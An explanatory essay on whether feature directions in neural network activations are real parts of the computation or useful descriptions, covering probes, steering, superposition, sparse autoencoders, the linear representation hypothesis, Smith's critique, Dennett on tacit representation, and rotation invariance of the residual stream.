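# Realism and pragmatism about feature directions in neural networks

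## Activations, directions and the two claims about them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, and nobody decides in advance what the intermediate results should mean. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what these intermediate results mean, and they often report that a language model represents a concept, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge, as a direction in a space of many dimensions.

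A realist about feature directions in a neural network holds that they are definite parts of how the network works, whether or not anyone finds them useful. A pragmatist judges a description of the network in terms of feature directions by what it lets people read, predict and change.

### Activation space

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The model's layers then change the list one after another. The list at a given layer and position in the text is the activation vector there, and the space of all possible lists at a layer is that layer's activation space. One could plot a list of two numbers as a point on paper, but according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the lists have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

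In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, much of the research concerns the residual stream. This is a running total. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's step (leaving out some rescaling) as

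h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old))

Here h is the stream, Attn is the attention part of the layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and MLP is the part that transforms each position separately. Anything a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

A direction in this space is an arrow of length one. The projection of an activation vector onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along it, and equals the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the direction stands for positive sentiment, the researcher reads this as a sentiment value of 5. The activation (5, 2.5) also projects to 5, so the sentiment value doesn't distinguish the two activations. They differ along (0.8,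 −0.6), at right angles to the sentiment direction, where (3, 4) projects to 0 and (5, 2.5) to 2.5.

Such a number measures different things for different concepts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that for a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, it may measure how much of the property is present. The Golden Gate Bridge does not come in degrees, so its number is better understood as how strongly the input evokes the bridge.

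### Probes, steering, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from activation vectors. The researcher collects labelled texts, records an activation vector h for each, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is high for one label and low for the other. High accuracy on new texts shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but not whether later layers use it. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99 per cent.

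Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a multiple of some vector to the activations while the network processes a text. The later layers then work from the altered values. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4), for example, gives (4.2, 5.6) and raises the projection from 5 to 7. In the best-known case, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed its value at ten times the normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz relate that the model then answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Directional patching is a related but gentler method, in which the researcher replaces only the value along one direction with the value from a different input.

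A network uses superposition when it stores more features in a space than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features must overlap, and overlapping features interfere with one another. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8), an exaggerated overlap. An input with A alone then gives a false reading of 0.6 on B. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input, because overlapping features then rarely occur together and a non-linear step can filter out the small false readings.

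Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. It predicts that single neurons will respond to several unrelated things. Researchers do find many such neurons, but they can also arise without superposition.

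If superposition holds, the individual coordinates of an activation vector are hard to interpret, since each contributes to many features. The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding candidate directions anyway, without labels. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the network under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list z, in which most entries should be zero. Its decoder gives every entry of z a direction of its own, multiplies each direction by its entry, and adds up the results. With the directions as the columns of a matrix D, training minimises

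‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖h − Dz‖² is the reconstruction error. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy h through its wide middle layer. Counting the non-zero entries would penalize them more directly, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also usually fix the directions at length one, because otherwise training could shrink z and stretch D to match, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser. The columns of D form the dictionary. Researchers name a dictionary entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active, which is how they named the Golden Gate Bridge direction.

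### Where the idea came from

Researchers found meaningful directions before large language models existed. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues were studying word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a small network learns, one for each word in a vocabulary. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". The step from male to female seemed to have the same direction and length whatever the starting word.

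Later tests gave weaker results. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one analogy test but under 30 per cent on a larger one. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) reports that the arrows between paired words were about as unlike one another as arrows between random words, although a flat boundary could still separate the two groups. A linear classifier can therefore succeed where there is no common arrow, and it is easy to confuse separability with a common arrow.

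The modern version of the idea comes from Elhage and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with values x₁ and x₂, and have directions W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Each additional feature adds a term of the same form. Only this way of combining features has to be linear, even if the computation that detects them in the text is arbitrarily complicated.

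They called this the linear representation hypothesis. The phrase had appeared earlier in a 1976 paper on how people picture numbers along a line and a 2001 paper on how animals order stimuli, but these have little to do with its present use. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers on Google Scholar that use the phrase, with 3 from earlier decades, 2 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. A substantial share of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

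The hypothesis is popular, but its meaning is not fully settled. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates a weak form, on which networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, on which they represent all features that way. The strong feature hypothesis of the title combines the strong form with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person can grasp in isolation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, corrected the original definition, which had conflated the idea that each feature occupies a single line with the idea that features behave linearly, combining by addition and growing stronger by scaling. Olah cared more about the linear behaviour, which also allows features that fill several dimensions.

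### What "feature" can mean

The word "feature" causes at least as much trouble as "linear". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively favoured defining features as properties of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to representing. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) found researchers using the word for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits.

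Four senses of "feature" matter most here. A feature can be a property of the input, such as the fact that a film review is favourable. It can also be a variable in the computation, a quantity the network computes on the way to its answer. Such a variable need not match anything in the text; Smith's example is the counter in a program's loop. Many papers use "feature" for a direction in activation space. Others, including *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), use it for one unit of a sparse autoencoder, which raises the question of how such units relate to human concepts.

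These meanings are easy to confuse. In the same *Circuits Updates*, Olah wrote that an autoencoder had found 13 million features, but that there must be at least a hundred times more, because Claude can answer questions about small San Francisco coffee shops for which no feature had been found. The 13 million are dictionary entries, whereas the missing features are things the network presumably represents, and expecting a dictionary entry for each requires a further assumption. It is safer to use "feature" for the property or variable and "feature direction" for the vector that supposedly represents it.

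### One direction, two claims

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They fed the models film reviews built from a template, whose adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative, and recorded the activations at the adjective. They computed a direction in five ways. The simplest subtracts the average activation for negative reviews from the average for positive ones. The other four use a linear probe, clustering, the activations' main axis of variation, and a search for the direction whose patching has the largest effect on the model's output.

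The five results were alike. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and in the first layer of GPT-2 small it ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 between the methods, against at most 0.02 for a random direction. Tigges and colleagues took the five to be noisy approximations of a single direction. "The model has a sentiment direction" can then mean either of two things:

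(a) This direction is a definite part of how the network works. It existed before anyone looked for it, and the five methods are imperfect ways of finding it.

(b) Describing the network with this direction lets people read and change sentiment. If another direction worked better for this, it would be the better description.

The experiments bear most directly on (b). To test reading, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme projections in a large sample of web text. The directions sorted these into positive and negative with 78 to 89 per cent accuracy, as judged by GPT-4. To test changing the model's output, they patched Pythia-1.4b on phrases from real film reviews. The direction from the search reversed the model's classification in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 17 per cent for the other four. A defender of (a) can cite how well the methods agree, but must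 still say which of the five directions, if any, is the one in the network, since a similarity of 0.73 is an angle of about 43 degrees.

More recent results can also be read in two ways. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) described 221 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference in activations between the good and bad versions pointed almost the same way whether the texts varied in tone or in audience, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. For a typical single pair of texts, though, this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. The measurements fit both the view that the shared direction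 is the model's sentiment direction and the view that it is the part of a larger sentiment representation that remains after averaging.

Five narrower questions help to locate the disagreement. Both sides can agree on one of them, which is whether sentiment is readable. Sentiment is readable if projecting the activations onto some vector, called the probe vector, gives its value. It is stored as a direction if the network adds a fixed vector, called the representation vector, to its activations whenever the text is positive. The two vectors can differ, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

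A direction is native if the network itself singles it out, rather than the analyst's method or choice of description picking it from among many. The network's own coordinates are the obvious candidates, but the directions Tigges and colleagues found were spread over many coordinates.

The network uses the direction if its output depends on the sentiment information there in the way the direction's name implies. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses use with readability. Successful steering does not fully establish use either, because pushing activations along a direction can change the output even if the network seldom relies on that direction without intervention.

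Claims (a) and (b) differ most over uniqueness. A direction is unique if no other direction or set of directions would fit the evidence equally well. A pragmatist can accept several good descriptions and choose among them by purpose, but a realist who speaks of *the* sentiment direction needs a reason to prefer one, and the usual methods do not supply it. A sparse autoencoder finds a set of directions that reconstructs the activations, but Joshi and colleagues observe that this does not show that no other set would do so. Barez and colleagues make the same point about steering, since a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be one of several structures in the network that affect refusal.

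## The realist claim and the arguments for it

The fullest statement of realism about feature directions comes from a critic. Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* in August 2024. Much of the field, Smith thought, was relying on a picture of neural networks that few people had spelled out. The picture amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

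1. Whatever a network computes with, it represents explicitly.
2. Each thing it represents explicitly is a direction in activation space.
3. Each of these directions has one meaning, which a person can understand in isolation.
4. So a large enough catalogue of directions and their meanings describes the network completely.

The word "explicitly" comes from the philosophy of mind. A system represents something explicitly when a specific part of it stands for that thing and the system uses that part accordingly, as a spreadsheet uses the number in a cell. Smith treats the first two premises together as the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and requires them to hold only for the vast majority of features. The third premise is monosemanticity.

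One premise can be true while another is false. A network might represent the days of the week explicitly, but as points on a circle rather than as separate directions, as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports in language models. A network might also compute only with directions, many of which mean nothing to us. Elhage and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had noticed, people might well not understand the feature at first. The premises also don't quite establish the conclusion, because the catalogue would have to record how the parts interact as well as list them.

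Smith was unsure whether any individual would defend the whole argument, but found that common practice implied it. Researchers often grade a sparse autoencoder by how easily someone can explain the texts that activate its entries. That is a sensible measure of success only if the directions have meanings that people can explain. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) mentions the hope of understanding and even controlling networks through a catalogue of interpretable features, and some researchers hoped to make models safe by checking every entry.

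Chris Olah's comments on undiscovered features, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, are realist in tone. Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope that at first showed only the brightest stars, the most common features, and now resolves fainter ones. The comparison implies that features, like stars, exist before anyone detects them. Olah also thought that most features might be too rare ever to resolve, a pessimistic view that still treats them as real. Smith points out that the argument for these missing features needs the first two premises, since it works only if a network can't hold its knowledge of, say, a coffee shop without a feature for it.

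### Why linear layers favour directions

The oldest argument for the realist picture concerns cost. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear: a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and only then applies a simple non-linear step. Suppose the activation vector is h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two features and W₁ and W₂ their directions. A neuron in the next layer, with weights v and constant b, computes

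v · h + b = x₁(v · W₁) + x₂(v · W₂) + b

and typically replaces a negative result with zero. To respond to the first feature, the neuron needs only weights that point along W₁. Take the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with v = (1, 0) and b = −0.6. If only the second feature is present, with value 1, the neuron computes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and stays silent. If only the first is present, it computes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and responds. A single neuron has read the feature and filtered out the interference in one step.

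Suppose the network stored a feature non-linearly, so that the feature is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A neuron that detected it would have to compute a positive number at the first two points and a negative number at the other two. But its results at the first two points add up to v₁ + v₂ + 2b, and so do its results at the other two. The same sum can't be both positive and negative, so no single neuron can detect the feature, whatever its weights. A network can still recover the feature by using more than one layer, but this uses up some of its limited depth.

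Elhage and colleagues give two further reasons. A neuron that matches its input against a template responds more strongly the better the match, so the obvious way to detect a feature produces a quantity that grows along a line. Directions also help a network generalise. If a later layer learns to respond to a "plural" direction in sentences about dogs, the same weights will respond to that direction in sentences about tax law.

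A reader's comment on beren's 2023 essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* gives another reason to expect linear features, one specific to superposition. When many features overlap, each reading contains some interference e from the others. If a layer reads a feature of value x linearly, switching the feature on changes the reading from e to e + x, a change of x whatever else is present. If the layer squares the reading, the change is (e + x)² − e² = x² + 2ex, which depends on the other features. The commenter suspected that linear storage is provably the most robust kind under these conditions, but didn't have a proof.

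These are good reasons to expect directions wherever one layer has to read what another has written. They are weaker for variables that a network can take several layers to unpack, and they don't show whether the directions mean anything to people. Elhage and colleagues also concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. In the example above, the two coordinates are linear features, and only "exactly one of the two" is not. A realist therefore needs an independent way to identify the variables the network uses. Otherwise, the claim that it stores them linearly is too easy to satisfy.

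### From toy models to the Golden Gate Bridge

The second argument is that the theory made a prediction that came true. The toy networks of 2022 packed five sparse features into two dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". On this view, the actual network represents the neurons of an imagined, much larger network, which has one neuron for every feature, as overlapping directions in a smaller space.

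Two mathematical results make the idea plausible. The number of directions that fit into a space at nearly right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Projecting a vector into a smaller space normally destroys information, but one can often recover the original if most of its entries were zero, a result known as compressed sensing. If language models store sparse features in superposition, a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions should find those features.

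Autoencoders might easily have found no interpretable directions in language models. Researchers at Anthropic first used them to find such directions in a model with a single layer. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million dictionary entries, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

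The autoencoder found structure that was not visible in individual neurons. In a random sample of entries from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had a correlation of 0.3 or less with even the best-matching neuron in the preceding layers, so most were not merely copies of neurons that could be found without an autoencoder. Randomly chosen entries were also easier to interpret, on average, than randomly chosen neurons.

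The entry for the Golden Gate Bridge received the most attention. Templeton and colleagues checked its label by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare the label with roughly a thousand texts that activated the entry. The texts that activated it most strongly fitted the label well, but texts about similar bridges and other landmarks also activated it less strongly. The entry responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It also had the highest average activation of any entry on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each language they showed, including Japanese, Russian and Greek.

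The researchers then set the entry to ten times its normal maximum, and the model identified itself as the bridge. This is good evidence because they had already chosen the label by looking at texts where the entry was active, and they intervened on texts where it was inactive. The label could therefore have failed in the new setting.

Other entries passed stricter tests. One responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues set this entry to three times its maximum and gave the model correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value and gave the model faulty code, the model produced the result that the corrected code would have returned. Another entry responded to functions that add numbers, including those that do so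 only by calling another function. When they set this entry to five times its maximum and gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

Realists have a simple explanation for these results. They say that the directions are variables in the model's computation and that the labels describe them roughly correctly. Someone who thinks the directions are only a convenient summary has to explain why a summary of one set of texts predicts the effect of an intervention on a different set, and why it does so both ways in the code example.

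The support for a complete catalogue is much weaker. Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate Bridge entry and three others for detailed study because their interpretations were straightforward, and warned that these did not represent the whole dictionary. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent outside the catalogue. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Fixing an entry at ten times its maximum also puts the model in a state it would not reach in normal operation. Steering works better for some entries than for others, and researchers at Anthropic report in a May 2026 note that an entry's connections to later parts of a model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

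Smith considers the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis well supported by results like these, but objects to concluding from many successful examples that everything in the network works the same way. A method that can only return directions will tend to succeed most on the parts of a network that directions describe well.

### Dog, greyhound and the loop counter

Monosemanticity requires each direction to have a single meaning, but it is hard to say what counts as a single meaning. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, it is unclear whether a network should have a direction for each, or one direction for dogs and some way of varying it.

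The same difficulty arises with the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary has an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. The smallest has an entry for popular tourist attractions, which responds to both the bridge and the Eiffel Tower. It also has one for transport infrastructure, which responds to bridges, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Each label is clear by itself, so none of these entries refutes monosemanticity. But if "tourist attractions" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" both count as single meanings, having a single meaning is not a demanding condition.

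The labels also fit the entries less closely than they first appeared to. In a follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson asked how reliably an entry responds when its concept is present, which is harder to measure than whether the concept is present when the entry responds. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short texts for relevance to each of the four concepts that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had examined in detail. For the three concepts common enough to study, the labels described the entries imperfectly, and there was some evidence that several entries together represented one broad topic.

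A larger dictionary can be a worse description of a network. Leo Gao of OpenAI had observed that an autoencoder of unlimited size could give every data point its own entry. Smith describes a more realistic case, in which a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six directions describe what it does, but an autoencoder with room for more might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". All nine would have clear meanings, and each would fit its inputs more precisely than "red" or "circle" does, but they would obscure the fact that the network handles colour and shape separately.

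Variables that have no counterpart in the input pose a different problem. A program that repeats a step five times usually keeps an explicit counter. If a network kept one, it might well store it as a direction, but a researcher who collected all the texts on which the counter stood at 3 would find nothing in common between them. One can understand a counter only by understanding the program that uses it. Smith doesn't claim that anyone has found such a variable within a single pass through a language model, but sees no reason to rule one out unless transformers are limited to rather shallow computations. Smith also argues that the usual method of labelling entries would miss it.

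Even when a variable corresponds to something in the text, the examples that activate it most strongly can be misleading. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found entries that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated these entries suggested something narrower. Adapting a remark of Wittgenstein's, Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere.

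These cases undermine the idea that one can understand the network by going through its directions one at a time and labelling each from examples. They don't count against the claim that the network works with directions. The coloured shapes case even presupposes that claim, since the complaint is that the autoencoder found the wrong directions.

### A preference that is written down nowhere

The premise that networks represent everything explicitly faces an older objection. In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the assumption, popular in cognitive science at the time, that there is no computation without representation. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains Dennett's alternatives to explicit representation. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" represents both sentences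 explicitly. It represents "Eeyore has ears" implicitly, because that follows from what it stores. Dennett says that a pocket calculator represents the rules of arithmetic tacitly. Engineers built its circuits to produce the right answers, but it contains neither the statement that 2 + 2 = 4 nor any statements from which this follows.

A calculator that looked up its answers in a stored table would be different because the table's entries would be explicit, but the two machines could give identical answers to every question.

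Dennett's best-known example is a chess program. A designer told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could rely on it and expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program amounted to the thought "I should get my queen out early".

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, objects that this doesn't yet show what Dennett wanted. The program might contain a rule for creating the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece under certain conditions. If those conditions usually arise early in the game, the program will construct the goal of deploying its queen while it runs, although no line of its code mentions that goal. What matters is which representations exist in the running system. This point helps the realist about neural networks. A network's weights are, so to speak, its code, and its activations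 are its running state, so something absent from the weights may still be present in the activations.

But Cummins also shows how the preference for bringing the queen out early could exist without ever being explicit. A chess program could consider its pieces in order of value, starting with the least valuable, and turn to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. If its scoring of moves rewards aggression, which is sensible later in the game, the less valuable pieces will score badly in the opening, where few moves are aggressive, and the program will reach the queen too soon. It will bring its queen out early in game after game as a by-product of the order in which it does things, although nothing in it ever represents doing so.

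Smith updates the example with AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Some of what AlphaZero has learned about the strength of a position is explicit, because one can read it off the part of the network that evaluates positions. But suppose it chooses move A over move B because, after a very deep search, the positions following A turned out better on average. The choice must be explicit somewhere, since the program has to make the move, but the reasons for it may be recorded only in the search as a whole.

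This example has a weakness as an objection to realism about directions, because AlphaZero's search is a conventional program wrapped around the network. A realist about what happens inside the network can accept everything Smith says about the whole system. Smith offers the case as proof that tacit competence is possible, and would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model. A more modest example from the same essay is harder for a realist to answer. A network that plays chess probably represents the board and the move it is about to make, but it need not contain anything that represents the rule for how knights move. Circuits and rules of thumb could produce legal knight moves without such a representation, much as the calculator's circuits produce correct sums.

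The realist can answer by restricting the first premise, saying that a network represents the variables it computes with but merely executes the rules that relate them. Cummins draws this distinction for ordinary programs. It saves the premise but weakens the conclusion, because a catalogue of variables then omits the rules. For some purposes that is a large omission. Many animals behave in ways that tend to maximise the number of their descendants without representing that goal, and Smith worries that an AI system's goals might be like this too. If so, a search of the system's feature directions for a goal would find nothing.

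Spitzer argues that the calculator and the animals do represent things. Spitzer borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. The calculator's circuits meet both conditions. Whether Spitzer is right about the word "represent" hardly matters for the catalogue, because either way the calculator can do arithmetic and has no part that one could label "the rules of arithmetic" and list next to its other parts.

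### Recognising Arabic with an Arabic feature

Smith's last objection is that pointing to a feature does not explain how the network arrived at it. If a network has a direction that is active on Arabic text, it is true and informative to say that the network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", but this identifies only where the result is and in what form. A direction that detects the letters of the Arabic alphabet and a direction that is sensitive to Arabic grammar could have the same label and be active on nearly the same texts, and the second would be far harder to explain. Someone who answers every question about how the network recognises something by pointing to a further feature that recognises it will never explain the recognition.

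Smith put this more strongly in a later review of the essay, arguing that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith compares the mistake to explaining vision by positing a little man inside the head who watches the input from the eyes, and thinks it was probably always fatal to any version of the strong feature hypothesis that includes monosemanticity.

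The regress seems fatal if the label on a direction is supposed to explain the network's understanding. But a realist can instead treat the Arabic direction as an intermediate result that earlier layers compute from simpler ones, such as directions for particular letters and word endings, which the network computes in turn from the tokens. This chain is finite, because each step requires less understanding than the step it explains, and the last steps are only multiplication and addition. The network does this arithmetic without representing how to do it. So the realist escapes the regress by accepting that some of the network's competence is tacit, which is what Dennett had been arguing.

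### Realism with fewer premises

A realist can give up the complete catalogue and still claim that some directions are definite parts of the network. The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet supports this position directly, and the cases of the loop counter, the knight and the calculator don't count against it. The position is enough for showing that a network represents a particular thing, such as an error in a piece of code, but showing that a network does *not* represent something would require knowing that the catalogue was complete.

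A bolder realist can hold that the network works almost entirely with directions, without requiring that people can understand them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the distinction philosophers draw between the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing in the system that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. One can be a realist about the vehicles and stay open-minded about their content. The loop counter then causes no difficulty, because it is a vehicle whose content concerns the program. But this form of realism is harder to check. Much of the evidence that the directions are real is that they make sense to people, so someone who no longer expects them to make sense needs another way to tell a real direction from an arbitrary one.

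Smith's review describes this second position, that directions are the network's main internal format whatever they mean, as the most interesting one that remains. Smith finds it more defensible than the full hypothesis but is still sceptical of it. Smith also thinks the essay should have been more confident in rejecting the full hypothesis, and that a better title would have said the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. According to Smith, the full hypothesis was extremely widespread when the essay appeared and is much less so now, and sparse autoencoders have turned out to be more useful for exploring a model than for finding its true variables.

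Few people, if any, still defend all three premises together, but parts of the picture survive in how researchers describe their goals. Williams and colleagues quote a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, which refers to "the true, disentangled features", and a 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, which refers to carving networks at their joints. Both phrases suggest that there is a correct way to divide a network into parts and that it can be discovered, but neither implies that every part will be a direction with a simple meaning.

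*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* comes closest to openly defending the strong linear claim. It proposes that networks represent things almost completely linearly. As evidence, it notes that linear probes work, that erasing a few dimensions can often remove a concept, and that people can average the weights of separately trained versions of an image generator and get a working model. A commenter pointed out that earlier work on erasing concepts had found non-linear components in how networks encode them. In reply, beren estimated that networks are about 90 per cent linear in how they represent features, but called the number completely uncalibrated. The essay also raises the more worrying possibility that people can perceive only the linear features and so keep finding them, while the rest of what the network does goes unnoticed.

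## Whether a network singles out directions of its own

One way to tell a real direction from an arbitrary one would be to show that the network itself singles it out. The network's coordinate axes are the obvious candidates, but a short algebraic argument suggests that they have no special status in the residual stream.

### Rotating the residual stream

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if multiplying by it changes no lengths or angles, so that it rotates or reflects the space. Its transpose Qᵀ, the same table of numbers with rows and columns swapped, undoes it, so QᵀQ leaves every vector as it was. Take a trained transformer, choose any orthogonal Q, and change the weights as follows:

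- Replace each token's starting vector e by Qe.
- Replace every matrix W that writes to the residual stream by QW.
- Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WQᵀ.

Everything that enters the stream now arrives rotated, so where the stream held h it now holds Qh. But each reader computes

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = W(QᵀQ)h = Wh

which is what it computed before. For example, a quarter turn sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The activation (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and the reading weights (0.6, 0.8) become (−0.8, 0.6). The reading used to be 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and now it is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The first coordinate went from 3 to −4 and nothing downstream changed.

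The invariance holds despite the non-linear steps. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the reading weights cancel the rotation before the MLP applies its non-linear step, and the writing weights restore it afterwards. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, and rotation doesn't change that length. In *SliceGPT* (2024), Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues proved the invariance for transformers that use RMSNorm. *ARO* (2026) points out that the invariance is exact only if the same rotation applies everywhere, from the token vectors through all the layers to the output.

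Engineers use this fact. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated models so that some coordinates carried little of the variation, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on test tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotation to remove unusually large coordinates, which make it hard to run a model with low-precision numbers.

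Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried random rotations on a language model with 200 million parameters. Its test loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02, and the rotations changed it only slightly, much less than retraining from a different random start would.

### On an axis, or fixed by the weights

A rotation changes the coordinates of directions but preserves their relation to the weights. Suppose one neuron adds the vector d to the stream when it responds, and a neuron in a later layer reads the stream with weights w. The direct effect of the first neuron on the second depends on w · d. A rotation Q turns these vectors into Qd and Qw, but the effect stays the same because (Qw) · (Qd) = w · d.

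"Native" can therefore mean that a direction lies on one of the network's axes, or that the network's weights fix it, whatever its coordinates are. The rotation argument counts only against the idea that axes matter. A realist can accept that the coordinates of the residual stream are a convention and still hold that the weights fix a sentiment direction that is spread over hundreds of coordinates.

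The weights fix far more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Each MLP neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, and each vocabulary token has its own output direction. Someone who picks one of these directions, or a combination of several, as the direction for sentiment still has to explain the choice.

A direction that rotates with the network when the coordinates change isn't necessarily one the network singles out. The difference in average activations between positive and negative film reviews rotates this way, but so does the difference between any two sets of texts, however arbitrary. Passing this test shows that a direction doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it may still depend on the analyst's choice of texts.

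### What can set an axis apart

Coordinates matter when an operation treats them one at a time, as the non-linear step inside an MLP does. If that step replaces negative numbers with zero, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 1), which the step leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Renumbering an MLP's neurons doesn't change what the network computes, but rotating their axes generally does. The computation depends on these axes, which makes them native in a strong sense.

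This doesn't make those axes the most meaningful directions in the space. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 256 neurons in an image classifier. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were. Directions they found by clustering the activations scored higher than the neurons.

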